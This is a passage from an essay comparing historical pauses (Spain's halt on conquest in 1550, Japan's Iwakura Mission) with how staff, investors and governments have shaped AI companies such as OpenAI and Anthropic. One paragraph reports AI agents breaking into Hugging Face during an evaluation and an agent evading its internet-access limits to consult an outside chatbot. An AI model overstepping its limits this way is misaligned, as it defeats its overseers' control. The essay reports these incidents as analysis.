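Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar who had translated Aristotle, spoke for three hours in defence of the wars. He argued that Indigenous peoples had committed grave sins, above all idolatry, and that their rough nature obliged them to serve more refined people. He also argued that conquest would spread Christianity faster and protect the weak among these peoples from human sacrifice. Las Casas replied by reading aloud for five days from a treatise of 550 folio pages. He held that Christians could punish people for abandoning the faith, but not for never having accepted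 it. He also argued that Aristotle's idea of natural slaves applied only to people who lived like wild animals, without laws, and that the peoples of Mexico and Peru plainly did not live that way.

The judges went home with a summary and met again in April 1551, although two tried to avoid coming. They never issued a joint ruling. Sepúlveda later claimed that all but one theologian had agreed with him. The council was still collecting written opinions in 1557, and Hanke found only one of them, by a Dr Anaya. He approved of conquest on condition that the crown paid for the expeditions and chose captains who would set a good example. This would have changed the captains' incentives considerably, because they normally raised the money themselves and recovered it, with a profit, from the people they conquered.

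### What the debate could still change

Charles had asked the judges for rules for future expeditions. Hanke agrees with Beltrán de Heredia that their job was not to rule on Sepúlveda's book or choose a winner. Nobody asked them whether settlers in the lands Spain had already conquered should give anything back. By 1550 Spaniards had conquered central Mexico and most of the Inca empire, and the settlers there had just recovered the right to leave their encomiendas to their children.

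Las Casas had written a manual telling priests to refuse absolution to encomienda holders who did not make restitution, and Sepúlveda denounced it as scandalous and diabolical. Hanke reports that the council censured Las Casas. But even he insisted that he wanted to replace bad arguments for the Spanish kings' title to the Americas with good ones, not to destroy the title.

A victory for Las Casas would therefore have protected people whom Spain had not yet conquered, in places such as Florida, the Chaco plains and southern Chile. That protection would have mattered greatly to them, but the most heavily populated regions had already fallen, and much of their population was dead, mainly from European diseases. As the previous section described, rewards become harder to withdraw once people have invested in them. In Spain's case, the early rewards also reduced the number of questions the government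 was willing to put to its moral advisers.

### How far the conquerors obeyed

Hanke found that officials strictly obeyed the halt at least in New Granada (roughly modern Colombia) and the Chaco, where the local governor protested vigorously. When expeditions in New Granada broke the order, the authorities told them to stop. In June 1555 the crown was still refusing to let the viceroy of Peru license a conquest. In Chile, however, Pedro de Valdivia, whose commission as governor dated from 1548, kept founding towns in Mapuche territory until the Mapuche killed him in December 1553.

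The first royal order that Hanke found permitting conquests again is dated 13 May 1556, a year before the council asked for what it described as the last judge's opinion. It gave the power to the Marquess of Cañete, the new viceroy of Peru. Settlers in Peru had revolted twice since 1544, and the country was full of soldiers without encomiendas. Cañete used expeditions partly to get these soldiers out of the country.

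Hanke calls the debate probably the most significant event in the history of the just-war question in the Americas. He credits it and the wider agitation with an ordinance of 1573, which replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification" and told explorers to use peaceful means first. Yet he concludes that the conquest did not stop, and that the question of just war had no great importance for the rest of the century. Earlier writers disagreed even more widely, and one Spanish historian seems to have thought there was no important movement against the conquest. The strongest evidence that the debate mattered is that officials refused licences people wanted between 1550 and 1555.

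### Japan's promise to make no major reforms

Samurai from a few southwestern domains, chiefly Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew Japan's last shogun in 1868 and set up a government in the emperor's name. In 1871 that government, backed by troops from Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa, replaced the domains, which had ruled themselves for centuries, with prefectures. Many of its leaders then went abroad.

The Iwakura Mission, named after the court noble Iwakura Tomomi, sailed from Yokohama on 23 December 1871 and returned in September 1873. Two of the most powerful men in the government, Kido Takayoshi of Chōshū and Ōkubo Toshimichi of Satsuma, went with him. According to the *Explanatory Column* of the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records (JACAR), an official archive, the mission was to pay courtesy calls, discuss revising the treaties that the shogunate had signed with Western countries, and study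 foreign laws and institutions. Its members wanted to learn how to make Japan strong enough to be treated as an equal, while the judges at Valladolid had set out to ask what was morally right. The mission is therefore evidence about how a government keeps a promise to wait, but provides little evidence about whether moral reflection works.

According to Caprio's *To Adopt a Small or Large State Mentality* (2020), the officials who stayed behind were told to handle routine business and not to start new policies. They and the officials who left put their agreement in writing. JACAR describes an important exception that let the caretaker government carry out measures to unify the administration after the domains were abolished.

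Almost anything could count as unifying the administration. While the mission was away, the caretakers created a national school system, introduced conscription, replaced the old land tax and changed religious policy. In May 1873 they also gave the central council more control over money and legislation. They called this *junshoku*, which means adding decoration, because they had promised not to make new reforms. The finance ministry lost powers as a result, and two of its senior officials resigned.

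Bad faith may not fully explain what the caretakers did. They had just abolished the country's local governments and needed to replace them. Farmers rioted over taxes, and former samurai protested too. Doing nothing for 21 months would have been hard, and postponing the land tax would also have had consequences.

Historians disagree about how much the leaders had settled before they left. The textbook chapter *Meiji Transformation (1868-1900)* says they had little idea of what they hoped to accomplish and disagreed about what to do. The political historian Kasahara (笠原 2007), in *廃藩政権と留守政府* (on the government that abolished the domains and its caretakers), thinks the upheavals of 1871 were carefully prepared, with Ōkubo taking the lead from 1870. If Kasahara is right, the mission had less to decide than its members' long absence suggests.

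Caprio similarly writes that some members of the mission came home thinking Japan should be a small, neutral state like Switzerland, but most wanted it to be a large, expanding one. Japan had annexed the northern island of Hokkaidō before the mission sailed. *Early Meiji Policies Towards the Ryukyus and the Taiwanese Aboriginal Territories* (2009) recounts how the government abolished the Ryukyu kingdom in the south while the mission was away. *Suitable Ships and the Hard Work of Imperialism* describes memoranda from about the same time in which officials discussed further expansion towards Taiwan.

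### The dispute over Korea

Korea had refused to accept Japan's letter announcing the new government in 1868, because some of its wording implied that the Japanese emperor ranked above the Korean king. Many former samurai wanted a war to punish Korea for this, but also because conscription had ended their monopoly on military service and the government was looking for ways to stop paying their hereditary stipends, which took up about a third of its spending. JACAR writes that the government hoped to turn their frustration outwards through foreign campaigns, much as Cañete had sent unemployed soldiers out of Peru.

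In August 1873 the caretakers decided to send Saigō Takamori, the most admired soldier in the country, as an envoy to Korea. Saigō's letters from that summer suggest he expected the Koreans to kill him, which would give Japan a reason to invade. Some historians think he hoped to negotiate and wrote the letters to win over the war party. Under the written agreement, the caretakers could not send him without Iwakura's approval. They had interpreted the agreement very freely on schools and taxes, but this time they waited for his approval.

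*The Iwakura Mission*, an article on the website Nippon.com, describes stopping the plan as the returning leaders' first task. Samurai Revolution's *On The 150th Anniversary of the Meiji Restoration (9)*, which is hostile to Ōkubo and calls him a dictator, reports that the cabinet met on 14 and 15 October. Saigō won the vote, but the chancellor fell ill, and Iwakura took his place and advised the emperor to postpone the embassy. The emperor agreed, and Saigō and four other councillors resigned. The returning leaders had kept the decision open by overruling the cabinet, which was supposed to make it.

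Ōkubo, in *Ōkubo Toshimichi's Opinion Against Korean Expedition, October 21, 1873*, objected that it was too early to invade Korea. He argued that the government was not yet firmly established, and that many people in the countryside opposed its reforms and would rise up if they saw a weakness. He did not say that an invasion would be wrong. Kido also opposed the plan in 1873, but in his diary for December 1868 he had hoped to accuse Korea of rudeness and attack it if it did not accept the blame. For this reason some historians see little difference in principle between the two sides and regard the quarrel largely as a struggle for power.

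The government's later conduct supports them. Its pause on the use of force abroad lasted about seven months, until it sent a military expedition to Taiwan in 1874. The expedition's official purpose was to punish the killing of shipwrecked Ryukyu islanders, but it was also partly meant to calm the former samurai. In 1875 a Japanese warship provoked a clash at Ganghwa Island, and Korea signed an unequal treaty the following year.

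The former samurai also turned on the government. Etō Shinpei, one of the councillors who had resigned with Saigō, led a rebellion in Saga in 1874. In 1876 the government banned most former samurai from wearing swords and converted their stipends into bonds that were worth much less to most of them. Another rising followed that autumn, and in 1877 Saigō led the largest, from Satsuma. The army, now made up mostly of conscripts, took seven months to defeat it, at a cost of about 42 million yen, or most of a year's revenue. Saigō died in the final battle. In 1878 former samurai murdered Ōkubo.

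The refusal over Korea gave these men a leader, but the government's later decisions about swords and stipends probably did more to make them fight. In his dissertation, Ghadimi (2019) interprets the rebellions as part of a wider contest over how to combine freedom and order, which he regards as the real Japanese revolution. On that reading, the rebels were more than a privileged class defending its income, though many of them would have found it hard to separate the two causes.

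### What each government had paid, and what it could refuse

The table compares the two pauses.

| | Spain, from 1550 | Japan, from 1871 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government tried to leave open | Whether and how to make new conquests | Major reforms at home, and later an expedition to Korea |
| What supporters already had | Encomiendas, which they could once again pass on | Hereditary stipends and military status, which the government was withdrawing |
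| Who could revolt | Settlers in Peru, months away from Spain by ship | Former samurai, including some of the army's own commanders |
| How far the pause held | About six years for new licences, with exceptions | Hardly at all for reforms; the Korean expedition never sailed, but a force went to Taiwan in 1874 |
| How it ended | The crown resumed conquests without a ruling | The mission returned and the government split |

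The Spanish halt to new conquests provoked less resistance than the New Laws because it took nothing from the people best able to resist. Settlers with encomiendas could accept the ban, which might even spare them some competition. The men who lost by it had no encomiendas and little influence. Charles was able to pause and reflect on the rest of the Americas partly because he had conceded to the settlers in Mexico and Peru. Similarly, if a dominant AI actor rewards its inner circle generously, it might face no objection from anyone important to a long reflection, because the reflection would no longer cover the questions they care about.

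The Japanese government asked its supporters to give up their old rewards and go without a new one at the same time. It survived because it had found replacements for these supporters. In 1871 it needed samurai troops to abolish the domains, but by 1877 its conscripts, many of them farmers' sons, could defeat the most formidable samurai in the country. The government was in most danger in the middle of this six-year change. If AI systems replaced a dominant actor's soldiers or staff, the actor might pass through a similar period, when it had alienated its old supporters but still needed them. Spain had no such substitute in Peru, so Gasca had to raise his army largely from the settlers themselves, and he paid them in encomiendas.

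The Japanese pause also had a natural end, unlike the Spanish one. Saigō's supporters had to wait only until Iwakura's ship came in, and they did, although they had a majority and most of the best troops. Interim constitutions, which a later section discusses, use fixed end dates partly for this reason. Charles's halt was to last until the judges reported, and nobody could make them report. After six years the crown, which had its own reasons for wanting soldiers to leave Peru, began issuing licences again.

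## What staff, investors and governments have demanded of AI companies

No AI company holds decisive power. Even the largest compete for engineers, money and customers, and any of them could lose its position within a few years. Their recent history shows what supporters ask for, and how often they get it, while a company still needs them, but it is poor evidence of how a dominant actor would behave. The most useful case is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which reserved a possibly enormous surplus for later use in 2019 and replaced that arrangement in 2025.

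### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders later decided that they needed a for-profit arm to attract talented people and raise large sums. OpenAI (2019) announced a company that capped the returns of investors and staff. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. OpenAI expected that, if the company succeeded, this surplus would be orders of magnitude larger than what it owed investors and staff.

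Several rules protected the arrangement. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. But OpenAI reserved the right to update the structure as the world changed.

OpenAI did not decide in 2019 how the nonprofit would use the potentially vast surplus, beyond benefiting humanity. That left the choice open, though it fell far short of a long reflection. The cap resembled the Windfall Clause (discussed in a later section), a proposed promise by AI companies to give away profits above a very high threshold.

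Later investors negotiated their own caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". But in 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap of 100 times would pass 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty. The nonprofit would have received a surplus only if OpenAI's returns exceeded a limit that doubled about every four years. Investors had therefore won a large concession before anyone proposed abolishing the cap.

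### The staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023).

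Over the weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, hired Altman and offered to take on the rest of the staff. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", as quoted by Vance, Ludlow and Savov in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*. The board, which had full legal authority over the company, gave way in four days, and Altman returned late on Tuesday.

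The share sale then went ahead. Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or perhaps more. If staff had sold all $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. During the crisis, Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the money had not yet arrived and that the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. She also understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter.

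Staff probably had motives besides money for signing the letter. The board never gave them a clear reason for the dismissal, many of them admired Altman, and seeing nearly all their colleagues sign gave them a reason to sign too. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes employees who did not want to work at Microsoft, partly because its culture was more bureaucratic and partly because they feared losing money. On this account the threat to leave was largely a bluff, but the board could not safely assume that.

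Selectorate theory helps to explain why the staff had so much power. Supporters who change sides normally risk losing their place. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk for all the staff at once, so the directors had nothing to threaten them with. The directors also could not replace the staff quickly enough to save the company.

OpenAI staff later got more chances to sell their shares. Fortune (2024) reported that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, would buy $1.6 billion of shares from current and former employees. Every eligible current employee could sell up to $10 million, while OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million. Staff who could still hurt the company by leaving therefore had a better guarantee than those who had already left. In October 2025 employees sold another $6.6 billion of shares, at a valuation of $500 billion.

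### How new investors helped to end the cap

From 2024, investors made their funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring. That October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a round led by Thrive. Under the reported terms, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete a restructuring within two years. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, which could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

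OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Critics, including former employees, had also campaigned against ending the nonprofit's control. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap. Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when a single AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

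OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Its investors can now earn unlimited returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth some $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees shared the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

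The two attorneys general attached conditions that protect the nonprofit Foundation's control more firmly than its claim to the surplus. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation safety committee can halt a model's release.

### What the nonprofit gave up

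Whether the nonprofit lost money in the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let C be the most that investors and staff could have received under their caps, and V the value that OpenAI eventually creates for its owners. The old arrangement would have given the nonprofit V − C if V was larger than C, and nothing otherwise. The new one gives it 0.26V, which is less than it would have received before if V is more than about 1.35 times C.

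OpenAI did not publish a figure for C. The table uses an assumed value of $1 trillion and leaves out the warrant, the shares that later investors receive, and the planned rise in the caps.

| Value created for owners | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
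| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

Without the cap on investors' returns, the Foundation is better off if OpenAI becomes a very large ordinary company, and much worse off if it becomes something like a dominant actor. The cap was written for the dominant-actor case, and OpenAI dropped it because it thought that case had become unlikely. If OpenAI was wrong, it will find it hard to bring the cap back, since the shares are now vested rewards that many holders have bought at full price.

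OpenAI has a reasonable defence. A 99% share of an enormous surplus is worth nothing if the company fails for lack of capital, and investors would not supply enough on the old terms. The surplus might also never have existed if the caps on investors' returns had kept rising by 20% a year. The Foundation still controls the company and can begin spending now, and it has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

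These points do more to justify the exchange than to show that nothing was lost. OpenAI had left most of a possible surplus to be decided on later, but it has now allotted nearly three-quarters of all returns to current shareholders. The Foundation's directors can still decide how to use its 26%. Supporters asked for an ordinary, uncapped share of the company's earnings, not control of the distant future, yet this was enough to remove most of what the nonprofit might have had to decide about.

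### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed listing

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated $38 million to it, sued to make it a nonprofit again. His lawyers argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves and sidelined the nonprofit, as KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports. Musk also wanted the court to remove both men and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company, and that he sued only after he had failed to gain control of OpenAI and founded a competitor.

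Altman testified that Musk had asked for total control of the for-profit company at the start and promised to reduce it over time. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that Altman did not believe the promise because, in his experience, leaders rarely gave up power over a successful company. Altman is an interested witness, but the episode still shows that people inside an AI company had thought about a leader who offers to give up power later, and that at least one of them thought the offer worthless.

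On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding two days later. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. According to the legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* on Mondaq, Musk asked for a separate final judgment so he could appeal at once, but the court had not granted one by about October. His competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were continuing, alongside mediation.

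The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, after raising $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion (Eadicicco and Duffy 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In September Altman postponed the listing to 2027, saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027.

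### Anthropic's trust and its public shareholders

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, never capped its investors' returns but tried to keep them from controlling the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public investors share the remaining 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

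Anthropic's trust protects the company's purpose from outside investors better than from insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not specifically for AI safety. The founders' power can end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds their special share. The founders' and employees' special shares disappear after that transition.

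In February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs for more capable models. It had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Although the condition concerns rivals rather than supporters, the two are hard to separate, because investors and staff have less reason to stay with a company that has fallen behind.

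Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The buyers wanted a share of the profits and accepted a small say in the company, which weakens the assumption that large investors insist on control.

Anthropic's stock market listing gave staff a way to turn their shares into cash. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders and largest holders up to 365. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The terms favour those most likely to want money soon and delay payment longest for those with the most influence over the company.

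Suppliers may prove more demanding than shareholders. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Six chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, also bought $26 billion of its shares in a private placement, so some of its suppliers are also shareholders.

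If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would still earn something from existing ones, and it could probably afford a pause of a year or two. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice its computing bills for the next year. The public offering and the private placement add about $105 billion. But even after spending all this money, it would need nearly $660 billion to meet its commitments, not counting salaries. That is almost ten years of revenue at the current rate. A pause much longer than a few years would require its suppliers to release it from its contracts, or its revenue to keep growing without better models.

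### Staff who wanted a slower pace, and the pauses of 2026

Some supporters have pushed in the opposite direction. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter supporting slower development, though most of them would expect to gain financially from faster progress, at least in the short run. However, signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the signatories were a small fraction of the industry's staff, whereas almost everyone at OpenAI signed the 2023 letter. The new letter shows that staff can want restraint as well as money, but not that they would resign to get it.

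OpenAI slowed down that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

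Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it allowed even a year or two to work on alignment (quoted in Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised to match it. The other two proposals depend on competitors and governments. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone.

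The cost of the pauses is hard to measure from outside. A shelved model earns nothing and gives rivals time to win its customers, but OpenAI continued to sell its existing models. Some of the delay may also have saved it money, since businesses are unlikely to buy an agent that ignores its limits. Investors don't seem to have organised against the pauses as they did against the board in 2023. OpenAI did have trouble raising money later in the year. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December had reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected. The pauses may have contributed, but AI shares in general had weakened that autumn, and the lower target valuation was still almost 50% above its valuation in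 March.

Amodei's essay does not seem to have troubled Anthropic's investors. Two months after it appeared, they paid more than the $70 to $78 a share the company first proposed, and the price opened 34% higher on the first day. They may have thought a slowdown was unlikely, or would hurt Anthropic no more than its rivals. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus describes AI systems that improve their successors as the core of the business and warns that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without them. A buyer could therefore have supported the essay and still expected rapid progress.

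Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The founders have enough votes to overrule outside shareholders, but nobody can easily make the founders keep this promise. Anthropic had already dropped a firmer promise in February.

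OpenAI paused for safety. When a model attacks other companies' computers, investors, staff and customers share a reason to accept a few weeks' delay. They would have no such reason to wait for a moral debate about who should own the stars. The pauses are good evidence that supporters will tolerate a short delay when they can see its purpose, but weak evidence that they would tolerate a long one.

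### What governments ask for and what allied states receive

Governments have sometimes pushed AI companies to do more than the companies wanted. According to its prospectus, Anthropic opposed the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US administration then moved to restrict its government business. A court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk (Financial Express, *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, 2026). Anthropic lost business but kept its restrictions, which would have been much harder for a company that depended mainly on government contracts.

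Allied states mostly want chips, data centres and protection from tariffs. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the companies involved. The campus is planned to use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In return, the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as their own.

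The chips arrived more slowly than announced. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the Emirates 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company. Because Washington approves chips in batches, it can withhold the next batch if an ally disappoints it. Chips also become outdated within several years, so an ally that wants to stay at the frontier must keep asking for more.

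Abu Dhabi may also obtain shares in OpenAI. Its investment fund MGX was among those in talks to join the company's latest funding round, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Unlike chips, shares would not become outdated, and the US government would find them harder to withhold.

Taiwan had more to offer because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, so it made a different kind of bargain. In January 2026, the United States agreed to lower its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in American chipmaking, energy and AI, and Taiwan's government was to guarantee another $250 billion of credit. Taiwan got tariff relief within months, but the American factories would take many years to build. Each new factory in Arizona makes the United States a little less dependent on Taiwan, which may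 be giving up bargaining power it will want later.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an external auditor and form a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The administration could immediately claim that it had acted on AI risk, and the companies could continue without new legal duties. The public will benefit later, if the auditors do their work and the companies listen to them.

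| Arrangement | What the United States gets | What the other side gets |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, from May 2025 | Investment in American data centres, over several years | Chips in batches from late 2025, and the first part of a campus due in 2026 |
| Taiwan, January 2026 | Factories and other investment, over many years | Lower tariffs, within months |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Controls and audits, as the companies set them up | Freedom to police themselves, at once |

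## Whether near-term rewards would use up what reflection is meant to decide

Staff, investors and governments have mostly demanded money from AI companies, or things that lead to money, such as chips and tariff relief. If a dominant actor's supporters wanted only that, the actor could probably satisfy them and still leave the largest questions open. After an AI-driven boom, a tiny share of what exists might make them richer than anybody alive today. For some rewards, this objection succeeds against the fourth step of the argument, that early rewards settle matters reflection was meant to decide.

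### What a tiny share would buy

The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. An actor that gave a star system to each of a million supporters would give away about 0.001% of the galaxy's stars, and billions of other galaxies would remain. The rewards might not even need to come from outside the solar system. *How to make the future better* says the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. If a million supporters shared 1% of that output, each would have ten times the energy Earth now receives from the sun. People outside the coalition could also do well, since Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that a very small amount of redistribution would let even the poor live like kings.

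The simplified formula for the price of loyalty seemed to rule this out, because it makes a leader pay supporters the same 11% of her budget however large the budget grows. But that result assumes that supporters value every extra unit of money equally. Suppose instead that each doubling of a person's income adds the same satisfaction, and that people outside the coalition live on an income of 1. The cheapest payment that keeps a supporter is then

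x = (R/W)^((1−δ)/(1−δW/S))

With the same coalition of 10, selectorate of 100 and δ of 0.9, a leader with a budget of 100 must give each supporter about 1.3, or 13 in total. If her budget grows to a million, she must give each about 3.5, or 35 in total, which is 0.0035% of her budget. A challenger could then offer each defector 100,000 instead of 10, but the defector would value the larger sum only five times as much. Supporters like these therefore require a smaller share of the leader's budget as the world gets richer.

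This calculation assumes the leader pays a fixed sum, but AI companies pay staff and investors largely in shares, which give the holder a fraction of whatever the company comes to own. Microsoft, other investors and staff own nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's shares, so if OpenAI became a dominant actor, they would have a claim to that fraction of its gains, however large. OpenAI's old cap on profits would have limited their claim to something closer to a fixed sum.

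*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the view, apparently held by serious people, that OpenAI shares will soon be tradable for moons and galaxies, and calls it doubtful that property rights would survive such a transition at all. If they did not survive, rewarding supporters with shares would not use up anything reflection is meant to decide, but supporters who expected property rights to end would not accept shares as payment.

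### Wants that level off and wants that don't

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives an optimistic model of what very rich people would do with their money. The benefit of spending more on oneself usually falls quickly. A second house adds less to its owner's life than the first, and a tenth adds almost nothing. Spending on a cause such as relieving suffering can stay worthwhile for much longer. So people spend mainly on themselves while they are poor, and as they grow rich they put their extra money into whichever kind of spending loses its value most slowly.

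Suppose a supporter would spend the first $10 million of his yearly income on himself and give the rest to a cause. He would give away 9% of an income of $11 million, 99% of $1 billion, and 99.999% of $1 trillion. So even if he cares only a little about the cause, he could end up giving it nearly everything if his income is large enough.

Real billionaires do not behave this way. As an earlier section noted, they give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that how rich people are today has very little correlation with the proportion they give, and that the correlation may be negative within rich countries. They also warn that the want that levels off most slowly may have nothing to do with helping others, such as a desire to build shrines to oneself or to own larger works of art than a rival. A dominant actor therefore has little reason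 to be reassured by the model even if it is correct, because making supporters rich would give them almost unlimited funds for whichever want is hardest to satisfy.

People whose wants hardly level off may be fairly common. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists of the relevant kind are about ten times as common among them as in the whole population, which implies that about one person in ten has such wants. If one of the ten supporters in the example is such a person, and the challenger offers everyone an equal share, the leader must give him about 11,000 of her million, more than 300 times what she must give the other nine combined.

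Even an ordinary wish, such as the wish for a longer life, might be unlimited. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that mansions soon lose their appeal but years of life may not. Usable energy is limited, and a mind needs it to keep thinking, so the owner of a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as the owner of one. This would matter only to very patient people. Someone who discounts the future at just 1% a year values a year of life a thousand years from now at less than a twenty-thousandth of a year today, so they would see almost no difference between living for ten thousand years and living for ten million.

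### Demands that cost little money

Some rewards use few of the actor's resources and still settle a great deal, and rank is sometimes one of them. If two allied governments each insist on being stronger than the other, doubling what both have satisfies neither. The actor can occasionally meet such a demand with a title or a more prominent seat in negotiations. But when allies measure rank in territory or computing power, every grant to one gives the other a reason to ask for more.

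Ideological programs vary in whether they can coexist with others. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary future and a smaller group wants to create as much welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the smaller group every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for because neither minds what the other does. A faction that wanted one religion for everybody, or a permanent ban on digital minds, could not accept such a bargain. The ban might take no resources to adopt, but it would settle one of the main questions that reflection was supposed to examine. An actor could therefore ask whether a supporter wants something for himself or wants to decide it for everybody.

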